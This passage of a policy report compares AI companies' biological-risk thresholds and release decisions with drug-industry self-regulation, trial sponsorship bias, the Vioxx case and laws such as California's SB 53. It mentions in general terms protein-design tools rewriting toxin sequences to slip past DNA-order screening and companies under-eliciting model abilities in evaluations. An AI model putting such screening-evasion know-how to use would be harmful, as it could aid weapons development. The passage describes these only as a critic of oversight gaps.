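The framework therefore doesn't show whether Google has ever compared a specialised model with the CBRN level. Such models may still be reviewed in other ways, because Google describes the framework as one part of a larger set of safety practices. AlphaFold 3 had its own review. When Google DeepMind launched the model in May 2024, nine days before publishing the first version of the framework, it said it had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry about the risks of successive AlphaFold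 models.

A consultation can suit an unusual model better than a standard test does. But it has no published threshold, so outsiders can't know what finding would have stopped the release.

Isomorphic's own system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), is even further from the framework. The company uses it to predict how molecules fit together and to estimate how tightly a possible drug will bind to its target. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together. The November funding announcement describes AI agents operating alongside these models.

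Neither Google's framework nor that funding announcement explains whether or how anyone reviews IsoDDE for misuse. Funding announcements don't usually cover such reviews, so the omission there isn't evidence either way. It is also unclear whether Google's framework would apply to Isomorphic, a separate company under the same parent, Alphabet. The framework distinguishes use by Google's employees from releases to "entities outside of Google" and doesn't mention other Alphabet companies.

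The distinction would matter if Isomorphic wanted an unreleased Gemini model. Google does not require misuse safeguards for use by its own staff. It can also skip the full capability assessment for a small, private release to outsiders if its internal decision-makers accept the risk. Either route could give a sister company earlier and freer access than its competitors get, similar to the access Anthropic's own scientists had. The published documents do not indicate that Isomorphic has received such access.

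### Who could use AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 together in the journal *Nature*. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which made it much more useful for designing drugs. Google had released AlphaFold 2's code, but it did not release AlphaFold 3's.

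Isomorphic could use the full model, while other scientists could use a free website, AlphaFold Server, for non-commercial research. At first, users of the website could run only a few predictions a day, and they had to choose small molecules from a short list, so a university chemist who had invented a new compound couldn't use it to see whether the compound would fit a disease protein.

Google was open about the commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI for science, told *Nature*'s reporters that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery commercially. *Nature* normally requires authors to share their code, but its editors said that possible biosecurity risks were among the things they considered when they allowed an exception.

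Many scientists objected. Critics argued in an open letter to the journal that researchers could not properly check or build on the work without the code. Within days, Google DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could then download the code for non-commercial purposes. The weights, which the code needs to make predictions, went only to academic researchers whose applications Google approved.

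These restrictions fit the commercial reason better than the safety one. They separated commercial from non-commercial users, but a drug company with known staff and secure laboratories is hardly more likely to make a weapon than an anonymous visitor to a free website. The short list of small molecules protected drug design in particular. A restriction designed mainly for biosecurity would have focused on dangerous subjects, such as the proteins of certain viruses, no matter who was asking.

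Approving applicants for the weights has some safety value, because Google can turn away people with no credible research purpose and cannot monitor how the weights are used once they are downloaded. But Google kept the ban on commercial use when it widened access, so drug companies could not qualify to use the model by passing a safety check, which they can do with GPT-Rosalind.

The restrictions also had a limited effect on what others could do. Other groups used the published description to build similar models, and by the end of 2024 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had released one, Boltz-1, that companies could use freely. Restricting one model can delay the spread of its abilities, but it can't do much more once competitors know how to reproduce them.

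A commercial motive is easier to establish for this decision than for any of the three companies' other decisions in biology, because an executive stated it. But Google restricted access, so someone who judged AI companies only by how strict they were would have counted the decision in Google's favour.

### Do specialised models need a threshold of their own?

People who would leave specialised models out of the thresholds argue that these models don't help beginners much. AlphaFold 3 can predict how a virus's protein might attach to a human cell, but it can't tell a beginner which protein to study, how to obtain the virus or why an experiment failed. Only someone who already had years of training and a laboratory could turn the prediction into a weapon.

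Most companies' thresholds concern help that AlphaFold 3 doesn't give. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, describes an emerging consensus that the critical point is when a model gives non-experts help such as specialised knowledge and troubleshooting. Restricting AlphaFold 3 would do little to prevent such help and would slow down much medical research.

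This is a good argument about novices, but it doesn't address the worry about experts. A skilled team may already know how to grow a virus or make a protein, but not know which design will work. Specialised models are meant to solve that problem. A threshold based on how well a model answers a beginner's questions could miss a specialised model completely, because the model would fall below it for reasons unrelated to how much it could help an expert.

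Microsoft researchers and their colleagues gave some evidence for this worry in *Science* in October 2025. They showed that protein-design programs could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that the software many DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed a large number of them. The researchers made none of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been poisonous. The researchers also helped develop a fix that caught most of the rewritten sequences. But the tools in the study were specialised, and a test of how well a chatbot teaches beginners would not have revealed the problem.

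General models are also making specialised ones easier to use. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 successfully used protein-design software. A person who couldn't operate the software alone might be able to ask an agent to do it. If so, specialised models' need for expert users, which is the main reason for treating them as safe, weakens each time general models improve.

Google could deal with part of this under its existing framework, without a new threshold. Its testers are supposed to give a model suitable extra tools and computing power to measure what an attacker could build with it. If they tested Gemini together with a program like AlphaFold 3, they would learn whether the combination helps people who couldn't use either one by itself. Google doesn't specify which tools the testers must include. Even from a thorough test of this kind, they would learn little about what a team of experts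 could do by using a specialised model directly. Google's 2024 threshold for experts came closest to covering that case.

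## Drug companies' codes of practice and how well they have worked

Britain's drug companies regulate themselves, as AI companies do, but they share one code, and a separate body hears complaints and publishes its rulings. That body often rules against companies, but mostly over things outsiders can see, such as misleading advertisements, and it charges them very little.

### The British code

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), a trade group for drug companies, first wrote its code on promoting prescription drugs in 1958. Claims about a drug must be accurate and balanced, for example, and a company must not promote a drug before it is approved or win doctors over with lavish dinners.

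The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) has handled complaints under the code since 1993, but it is not fully separate from the industry. PMCPA's *Pilot limitation period policy in relation to historical complaints* (2026) describes the authority as a division of the ABPI. Drug companies fund it through a levy and charges, and the ABPI's board appoints the people who hear appeals. ABPI members must approve changes to the complaints procedure, and a working group of members helped develop the changes the PMCPA (2026) proposed in August.

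The code is also backed by law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British drug regulator, enforces the rules on advertising medicines but leaves most complaints to the PMCPA. Alex Fell, the PMCPA's chief executive, calls self-regulation "a privilege", which suggests the industry could lose it.

### What happens to a complaint

Anyone can complain, even anonymously, but a company must first try to settle a dispute with a rival directly. A case manager, who takes no part in judging the case, decides whether there is enough evidence to proceed. According to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, the authority received 262 complaints that year, of which 70 did not involve a drug company and 100 went ahead.

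At least two panel members judge each case on evidence from both sides. The complainant has to show that the company probably broke the code. The PMCPA can ask others for evidence, but describes itself as "not an investigatory body". Someone who suspects wrongdoing inside a company but has no documents will therefore probably lose.

Either side can appeal to a board of doctors, pharmacists, a nurse, public and patient representatives, and drug company executives. Independent members must outnumber the executives in every case.

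A company that loses a case must promise to stop what it was doing and take all possible steps to avoid repeating it. In 2025 ABPI members paid £5,000 for each matter they lost, or £13,000 if they appealed and lost again. The PMCPA says these charges are meant to help pay for handling complaints and are not fines. If a company breaches Clause 2, which covers conduct that discredits the industry, the PMCPA also advertises the case in the medical press. The appeal board can order an audit, a correction or a public reprimand. It can also report the company to the ABPI's board, which may suspend or expel it.

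The PMCPA publishes a report on every completed case. Complaints received in 2024 took an average of 52 weeks to resolve, by which time an advertising campaign may be over.

### The American code

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main American trade group, has a code that is just as detailed about conduct but much weaker on enforcement. The *Code on Interactions with Health Care Professionals*, in force since January 2022, bans gifts as small as branded pens and tells companies not to pay for alcohol at their talks for doctors. Companies that commit to the code can certify each year that they have procedures for following it, and PhRMA lists them on a website. PhRMA passes any complaint it receives about a company to that company's own chief compliance officer. The code's section on compliance provides for no panel or penalties.

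PhRMA also encourages an outside check at least every three years. Merck's *Statement on PhRMA Revised Marketing Code* (2024) reports that the company follows this advice. But the check covers a company's policies and procedures, which may pass even if its sales staff ignore them.

American drug companies face a greater threat of government enforcement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates promotion directly, and the Department of Justice pursues companies that break the law. California also requires drug companies doing business there to have a compliance programme, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2008) pointed out.

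### Breaches in Britain and Sweden

*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) is the most detailed study of how such codes work. It covers the complaints and rulings from 2004 to 2012 in Britain and Sweden, two countries that both industry and regulators had praised for effective self-regulation.

| | Britain | Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- |
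| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach of the code | 597 | 536 |
| Cases considered especially serious | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from the body's own monitoring | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Average charges per year, 2009 to 2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

Each country averaged more than one breach a week. At the British rate, a company with sales of €1 billion a year would have paid about €51,000 in charges. American drug companies spent an estimated 9% of their sales on promotion in 2010. If British companies spent a similar share, the charges added very little to their marketing budgets.

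Both the Swedish and British bodies were supposed to check advertisements themselves, but monitoring led to 44% of Sweden's serious cases and none of Britain's. Swedish companies had to send in copies of their advertisements, while British companies had to do so only on request. Britain found only slightly more breaches than Sweden, although it has more than six times the population. The comparison is imperfect, because the Swedish figures include drugs sold without a prescription and the amount of advertising isn't proportional to population, but the British system probably missed many breaches.

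Zetterqvist and colleagues conclude that self-regulation failed to deter misconduct. Seven companies, including Pfizer, Novartis and AstraZeneca, each committed more than ten serious breaches. Bayer kept advertising its impotence drug Levitra as fast-acting despite three rulings against the claim.

The number of breaches found could also count in the system's favour, since a body that existed only to protect its members would rarely rule against them. I think both readings are partly right. The panels were willing to find fault, but companies had little reason to care about the rulings.

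The charges have risen since then but are still small. The PMCPA collected £1.64 million in 2025, which would be less than 0.02% of British drug sales even if sales had not grown since 2012. It found at least one breach in 58% of the cases that began in 2024, down from 74% for 2022. Companies may be behaving better, or the complaints may be weaker. Current and former staff and contractors brought 23 of the 2023 cases that went ahead, but only two of those from 2025.

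### Promotion for unapproved uses

Complaints from staff matter because they can reveal what nobody outside the company would see. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016) examines British rulings on off-label promotion, which is promoting a drug for a use, dose or group of patients that the regulator has not approved. Companies may not do this, although doctors may prescribe drugs off-label.

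The researchers found 74 such cases between 2003 and 2012, involving 43 companies. Nineteen of those companies broke the rule more than once. Rival companies brought 57% of the cases and health professionals 22%, while the PMCPA's own monitoring led to one. The charges totalled about £260,000, or roughly £3,500 a case.

The researchers compared these cases with 41 complaints by whistleblowers in the United States, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. Thirty-seven of the American complaints described practices inside the company, such as incentives for staff to promote unapproved uses. Only two of the British cases did, and both came from anonymous employees. Nearly all the British cases concerned printed material that a rival or a doctor could read.

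The same drug sometimes led to cases in both Britain and America. In 2007 a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary was charged £2,500 in Britain over an advertisement implying that its antipsychotic Risperdal was suitable for young people. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson settled an American case for $2.2 billion, over allegations that included paying doctors speaker fees to influence their prescribing to children. The American case covered several years and other groups of patients, so the two sums do not fairly show how each country punishes the same act. But the British panel had only an advertisement to judge, while American investigators could demand company records and question witnesses.

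Some of the difference may reflect how the two health systems work. Even so, a system based on outsiders' complaints would have difficulty finding a hidden campaign, and it would have the same difficulty with a biological threshold. Outsiders can read an AI company's published system card, but they can't see a test result that the company left out or an argument between its staff. Nobody outside Anthropic could easily have discovered that its biological classifiers weren't running on its contractors' conversations.

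### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

The clearest recent effect of the British code was the two-year suspension from the ABPI of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that later adopted Claude Science. The company had sponsored a course that taught health professionals how to set up a weight-loss service. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years* reports that the PMCPA investigated the sponsorship between June 2021 and November 2022, and that the course was "clearly linked" to the promotion of Saxenda, the company's own weight-loss drug. pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI after code breach* reports at least seven breaches, including of Clause 2.

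The ABPI's board ordered a further audit and then suspended Novo Nordisk in March 2023, the eighth suspension in 40 years. The ABPI removed the company from the ABPI's board and all its groups, cut off its access to ABPI briefings, and required more audits in late 2023 and 2024. The company still had to follow the code.

Suspension did not stop Novo Nordisk selling drugs, and the company launched Wegovy, a newer and more effective weight-loss drug, in Britain in September 2023. The damage to its reputation may have mattered more. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), a professional body for doctors, ended its partnership with the company and returned outstanding grants. The PMCPA describes publicity as its main sanction, and in this case publicity led an organisation outside the industry to act against the company too.

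pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension* reports that the company regained its membership after showing "significant and sustained improvements". This is good evidence that repeated audits and the threat of continued suspension can make a company change its procedures, but weaker evidence of a lasting change in conduct. Novo Nordisk was already among the seven companies with more than ten serious breaches in the 2004 to 2012 study, and some of its breaches involved promoting a diabetes drug at sponsored meetings disguised as scientific ones. The PMCPA has also found it in breach of Clause 2 again, over a complaint received in 2024, although the conduct may have taken place earlier.

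### What AI safety frameworks lack

| | British code | American code | AI safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the rules | The trade group | The trade group | Each company |
| Who handles an outsider's complaint | The PMCPA | The company concerned | No shared body |
| Who decides if a company broke the rules | A panel, then a mostly independent appeal board | The company | The company, sometimes with outside advice |
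| What the public sees | A report on every completed case | A list of companies that certified | The company's own account of its tests and decisions |
| Penalties under the rules | Charges, bad publicity, audits, suspension | None set out | None imposed from outside |
| The state's role | The MHRA enforces advertising law | The FDA and Justice Department enforce the law | New laws, including in the EU and California |

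AI safety frameworks are closer to the American code than to the British one, but they don't have decades of state enforcement behind them. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's nearest equivalent to the ABPI, publishes guidance but doesn't rule on complaints against its members.

A shared code would have made some of the decisions described earlier harder for one company to make alone. Under such a code, Anthropic could not have rewritten CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, two days before publishing a system card that relied on the new wording. Someone who thought Mythos 5 had crossed the old threshold could have asked a panel to decide, and the panel would have published its reasons. A shared code would also partly answer Anthropic's argument that a careful company cannot hold back while its rivals carry on, because the same rule would apply to all of them.

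But AI companies would have to agree on the code first, and the least cautious companies could insist on a weak one or refuse to join. A drug company can reject the PMCPA's authority too, but the PMCPA then refers the complaint to the MHRA.

Copying the British procedure exactly could be a step backwards from Anthropic's 2025 policy, which put the burden of proof on the company. The British procedure puts it on the complainant, who would have almost none of the evidence in a dispute about a biological threshold. The Swedish practice of making companies submit material for checking would suit AI better, if it covered full test results as well as published claims.

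### Where the comparison fails

These codes deal with promotion, where a late ruling can still do some good because the company can withdraw and correct a misleading advertisement. But if an AI company wrongly decides that a model is safe, the first sign of the mistake could be an attack, and a later ruling would not help the victims.

A panel judging off-label promotion also has a firm standard, because it can compare an advertisement with the uses the regulator has approved. Biological thresholds have no equivalent standard, so a panel would have to decide for itself what "significantly help" means.

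Before a drug goes on sale, a regulator decides whether it is safe enough, a decision governments have never left to an industry code. The regulator relies on trials that have their own problems with company influence. An AI company's decision to release a powerful biology model is more like approving a drug than advertising one.

Drug companies' record on promotion may also make AI companies look less trustworthy than they are. A misleading advertisement can bring in far more money than it costs in charges, whereas an attack traced to an AI company's model could ruin the company. But most of the decisions behind a threshold are smaller, such as whether to run another week of tests or how many harmless requests a classifier may block. In those decisions, caution hurts the business immediately while the danger is remote, and drug companies broke their code most often under similar conditions.

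## How drug companies' interests affect trials, and the rules that limit it

Drug companies pay for most of the trials of their own drugs, much as AI companies run the tests used to decide whether their own models are dangerous. Company-funded trials report favorable results more often than other trials do, usually without anyone inventing data. Marketing codes do little about this, but other rules do more. Companies have to name a trial's main outcome in advance, independent committees can look at the results during the trial, and a regulator can refuse to let the drug go on sale. AI companies' biological tests have few comparable safeguards.

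### Who pays and what the trial finds

The main evidence on funding comes from a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. It combined 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

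The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

Only four of the papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported favourable safety results, and the estimate was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction. Biological evaluations of AI models also look for harm, so the drug trial evidence is weakest on the comparison most relevant to them.

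Companies might also get better results because they pay for trials only of drugs they expect to work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of the difference arose because companies were less likely to publish trials in which their drug did badly.

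Industry-sponsored studies don't always report larger benefits from a drug. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found smaller benefits in the industry-sponsored animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs, although those studies still drew favourable conclusions more often.

### How an honest trial can mislead

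A company can influence a trial's result by choosing what to compare its drug with. Almost any working drug looks good against a placebo, but doctors usually need to know whether it beats the treatment they already use. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, a review of 157 trials of drugs made from living cells or their products, found that industry-funded trials were more likely to use a placebo or no comparison treatment. *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that a company can also make a rival drug look weak by testing it at too low a dose, or toxic by testing it at too high a dose.

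The same list includes measuring many outcomes and publishing the best ones. Researchers normally call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. But if a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. The researchers can report that outcome accurately and still mislead anyone who doesn't know about the other nine.

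A company can also choose which period of a trial to report. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of the painkiller celecoxib whose authors reported fewer stomach ulcers than with other drugs after six months. They already had the 12-month results, which showed no advantage.

Finally, somebody has to decide which patients and events to count. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. An on-treatment analysis counts only what happens while they take it, or shortly afterwards. An on-treatment analysis can be better at detecting a side effect that appears during use, but it misses harm that develops later. It can also mislead if the people the drug makes ill tend to stop taking it.

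### Naming the outcome in advance

Most of these choices do less damage if the researchers make them before they see the results. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to consider a trial for publication unless its researchers entered it in a public registry by the time they enrolled the first patient. A US law passed in 2007 requires many trials to appear in the government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of starting. The entry must name the primary outcome, the one by which the researchers will judge the trial. Anyone can then check whether the researchers published an article and whether it reports that outcome.

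*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so many of them could have been reported as successes under the earlier practices. Neither placebo use nor industry support explained the fewer positive results well. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, and nearly all of them had some industry support, which should have made positive results more likely.

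Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that comparing trials from before and after 2000 can't isolate the effect of registration. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had also started receiving money before the registry opened in 2000, so registration can't have shaped their original designs, though it may have limited what their researchers could report. The sample is small and contains no trials run purely by drug companies.

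*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) has stronger evidence because it compares registered and unregistered trials from the same period and often from the same sponsor. It covers 10,120 results from 4,810 drug trials. If nobody is selecting results, the number that just reach statistical significance should be close to the number that just miss it. The number jumped suspiciously at the 5% threshold among trials registered late, but not among trials registered before they started. Oostrom also found that sponsored drugs' advantage shrank after the journals introduced their rule.

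A company can register a trial's outcome measure in advance and still decide later how to analyse the results. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't require a full plan for analysing the data, and researchers can change an entry later, although the registry keeps the old versions.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows what can happen when a sign of danger threatens a successful product. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Its selling point was being easier on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial, which compared it with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx did cause less stomach trouble, but in the data Merck's researchers sent to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 17 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

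VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks between the Vioxx and naproxen groups could mean that Vioxx caused them or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks to explain the whole difference.

Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, three more than the article reported. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the journal's editors, said that at least two of the article's authors had known about the other three more than four months before publication. Including them raised the risk on Vioxx from 4.25 times that on naproxen to five times. All three patients had no existing reason to take aspirin for their hearts, so leaving them out made the danger look more confined to people already at high risk. According to the medical journal CMAJ,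 Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date it had fixed in advance. Such a cut-off normally protects against selective reporting, but here it gave the company a reason to leave out bad news it already had. The authors could have kept to the date in the main analysis and reported the later heart attacks alongside it.

Merck was also testing Vioxx against a placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from later lawsuits to trace what the company knew. Kronmal had worked for a lawyer suing Merck, but the figures come from Merck's own files. In April 2001, a Merck statistician analyzed two of the trials by intention to treat and found 34 deaths among 1,069 people on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. Adjusted for age and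 sex, the risk of death was about three times as high on Vioxx.

Three months later, Merck sent the FDA figures that mostly covered deaths during or soon after treatment. These showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, a much less alarming gap. Merck told the FDA the differences were small and probably due to chance. The FDA didn't receive the intention-to-treat figures until 2003.

Merck spent over $100 million a year advertising Vioxx to the public. Topol (2004) argues in *Failing the Public Health* that the company could have run a trial designed to measure heart risk for a fraction of that money. Topol, a heart specialist who had helped warn of the risk in 2001, also blames the FDA for doing little beyond requiring a warning in the package leaflet in April 2002.

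The answer came from a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Among its 2,600 patients, 3.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. Because the comparison was with placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. Topol estimated that tens of thousands of them might have had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious event because of the drug.

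When Merck withdrew Vioxx, it gave up a drug with $2.5 billion in sales in 2003, and its shares fell 27% that day. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, believed the company could have kept selling the drug with a new warning, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck's commercial interest seems to have affected how it interpreted ambiguous evidence more than how it acted once the evidence was clear. Gilmartin told CNN (2004) that the colon trial was Merck's first confirmation of a heart risk compared with placebo. That may be literally true, but by then the company had known about the extra deaths in the Alzheimer's trials for more than three years.

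### Independent data monitoring committees

In a blinded trial, the doctors treating the patients can't see whether one group is doing worse. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, usually doctors and statisticians who have no other part in the trial. The committee looks at each group's results while the trial is running, and can recommend stopping early if a treatment is clearly harmful, or so clearly effective that it would be wrong to withhold it.

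The colon trial had such a committee, which recommended ending the trial after it saw the extra heart attacks and strokes. Gilmartin said Merck learned of the recommendation on 23 September 2004, and the company withdrew Vioxx a week later.

In December 2001 the FDA asked Merck whether the safety board for the larger of the two Alzheimer's trials knew about the extra deaths, and Merck answered that the trial had no safety board. Merck hadn't told the hospitals' ethics boards about the deaths either, because it did not believe it had found a safety problem. The trial went on for about two years after the internal analysis, and in that time another 20 people taking Vioxx died, as did 12 taking placebo. Psaty and Kronmal think a safety board would have stopped the trial early.

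They conclude that a company's financial interest in a drug should disqualify it from doing the committee's job. But committee members can also have conflicts of interest. According to Testing Treatments, a website about medical research, people later raised questions about some members of VIGOR's committee.

A monitoring committee also can't correct a badly designed trial or make a company publish the results. Decker and Ottaviani looked for suspicious clusters of significant results and found that registration made a clear difference, but having a committee did not.

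### The regulator's power to refuse

The strongest check on a drug company is that it can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it. The company tests the drug on increasing numbers of people and submits the results to the FDA, which decides whether they show that the drug works and is safe enough. For an antidepressant, the FDA recommends three to five controlled trials, including comparisons with a placebo and with the current standard treatment. Late-stage trials cost an average of $35 million each, and companies pay for them because they can't sell the drug without them.

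The regulator still relies largely on the company's own trials. The studies Merck submitted for Vioxx's approval were mostly small and focused on inflammation, although its scientists already knew that the drug might affect blood clotting. Oostrom roughly estimates that regulators would approve about 10% fewer psychiatric drugs if they fully accounted for the effect of sponsorship. Refusing a new drug is also much easier than withdrawing one that millions of people depend on, and most of the FDA's failures over Vioxx came after approval.

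### How AI companies' biological tests compare

The table compares a company testing a new drug with an AI company testing its own model. It leaves out recent laws on AI.

| | New drug | AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the test | The company, with guidance from the regulator | The company |
| Is the level of concern fixed in advance? | The primary outcome is in a public registry | The general threshold is public, but the levels for each test often appear only with the results |
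| Who sees the raw data | The company, the regulator and, during the trial, any monitoring committee | The company and any outsiders it invites |
| Who can stop release | The regulator | The company's executives, and in some companies its board |

A drug company usually hopes to find a difference between its drug and the comparison, while an AI company has an easier time if its model doesn't help people do more than they already could. A trial with too few people to detect a difference wastes money for a company trying to prove that its drug works, but it can help an AI company that wants to report no clear uplift. Drug companies are also tempted to run trials that are too small when they want to show that their drug is no worse than a rival's, or that it does no harm.

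An AI company can also weaken a test by putting little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, much like testing a drug's side effects at a low dose. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that companies do underestimate their models for this reason.

The choice of outcome may matter even more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of computer tasks with expert scores. In the eight-week laboratory trial, AI did not significantly help beginners finish the work. A company could cite the laboratory trial to call its models safe or the computer-task study to justify strict safeguards.

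The laboratory trial also shows that the methods of drug research can work for AI. Its researchers registered the main outcome in advance, fixed their plan of analysis before they knew who had been in which group, and had the participants' work judged blind. Without a plan, they could have chosen which result on growing cells to present as their main finding, because the results depended on which participants they counted. Among everyone who started, the benefit of AI narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

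AI companies' own tests seldom have this protection. Anthropic set levels of concern for its uplift trial of Opus 4, but outsiders must rely on its account of when it chose them. The Alignment Forum critique criticizes OpenAI for describing its models as close to its High threshold in biology without explaining how it reached that conclusion or what results would have changed it. Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel weapons just before relying on it. A drug company that changed a trial's primary outcome so late would leave a dated record in the registry, where critics could find it.

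*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk AI organisations register their research plans with an outside authority, much as drug companies register trials. The proposal is meant to catch forbidden research before it starts, but the same system could hold companies to their plans for testing biological danger. If a plan contained details that might help an attacker, the company could file it privately and publish only the date and the levels of concern.

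Access to data is poor in both industries. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that data were openly available for only five of 409 industry-sponsored trials. But the FDA can examine a drug company's data even when the public can't, and Kronmal reanalysed the Alzheimer's trials from files that Merck had given the FDA. The public usually has to judge an AI model from its developer's summary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, because existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the tests' quality. Better reporting would help, but a report can still omit important analysis. Merck's published articles on the Alzheimer's trials listed deaths but left out the analysis that showed how worrying they were.

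AI companies also lack a close equivalent of a monitoring committee. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, as a monitoring committee does, but its members are company leaders. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' frameworks, found that the companies set conditions for halting a release but said only that they intended to explore oversight by outsiders or boards. If a committee of outsiders received the biological results at the same time as the chief executive, it would be much harder for a company to overlook an unwelcome result.

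Drug approvals and AI releases differ most when the evidence is unclear. A drug company has to prove to a regulator that its drug works and is safe enough, so the drug stays off the market while there is doubt. An AI company decides for itself whether its model has reached the company's threshold, and it can still release the model if it is unsure. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to the rule for drugs by putting the burden of proof on the company, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met that burden, and it has since dropped the requirement.

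In one respect, an AI company has less reason than a drug company to hide a bad result. A drug that fails its trials may earn nothing, while a model that crosses a biological threshold can still go on sale with suitable safeguards. OpenAI, for example, determined that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had reached its High threshold and sold it to approved organisations. A company has more reason to hide a result when the safeguards would block work that customers want to pay for, or when it can't build them in time.

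Drug-style trials would also be slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, while AI companies now release new models every few months. Requiring such a trial before every release would delay many harmless models. A company could run the full trial only after large jumps in ability, but at present the company itself would decide which jumps were large enough.

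## Laws and outside reviewers that can check a company's threshold

No American official can reject an AI company's biological threshold the way a drug regulator can refuse a new drug. California makes the largest companies publish their thresholds, follow them and explain any important change, and New York will do the same from January 2027. European Union officials have more power because they can see a company's unredacted rules and order it to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Outside evaluators now work within Anthropic and OpenAI, but most specialise in dangers other than biology.

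### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risks. These risks include a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon.

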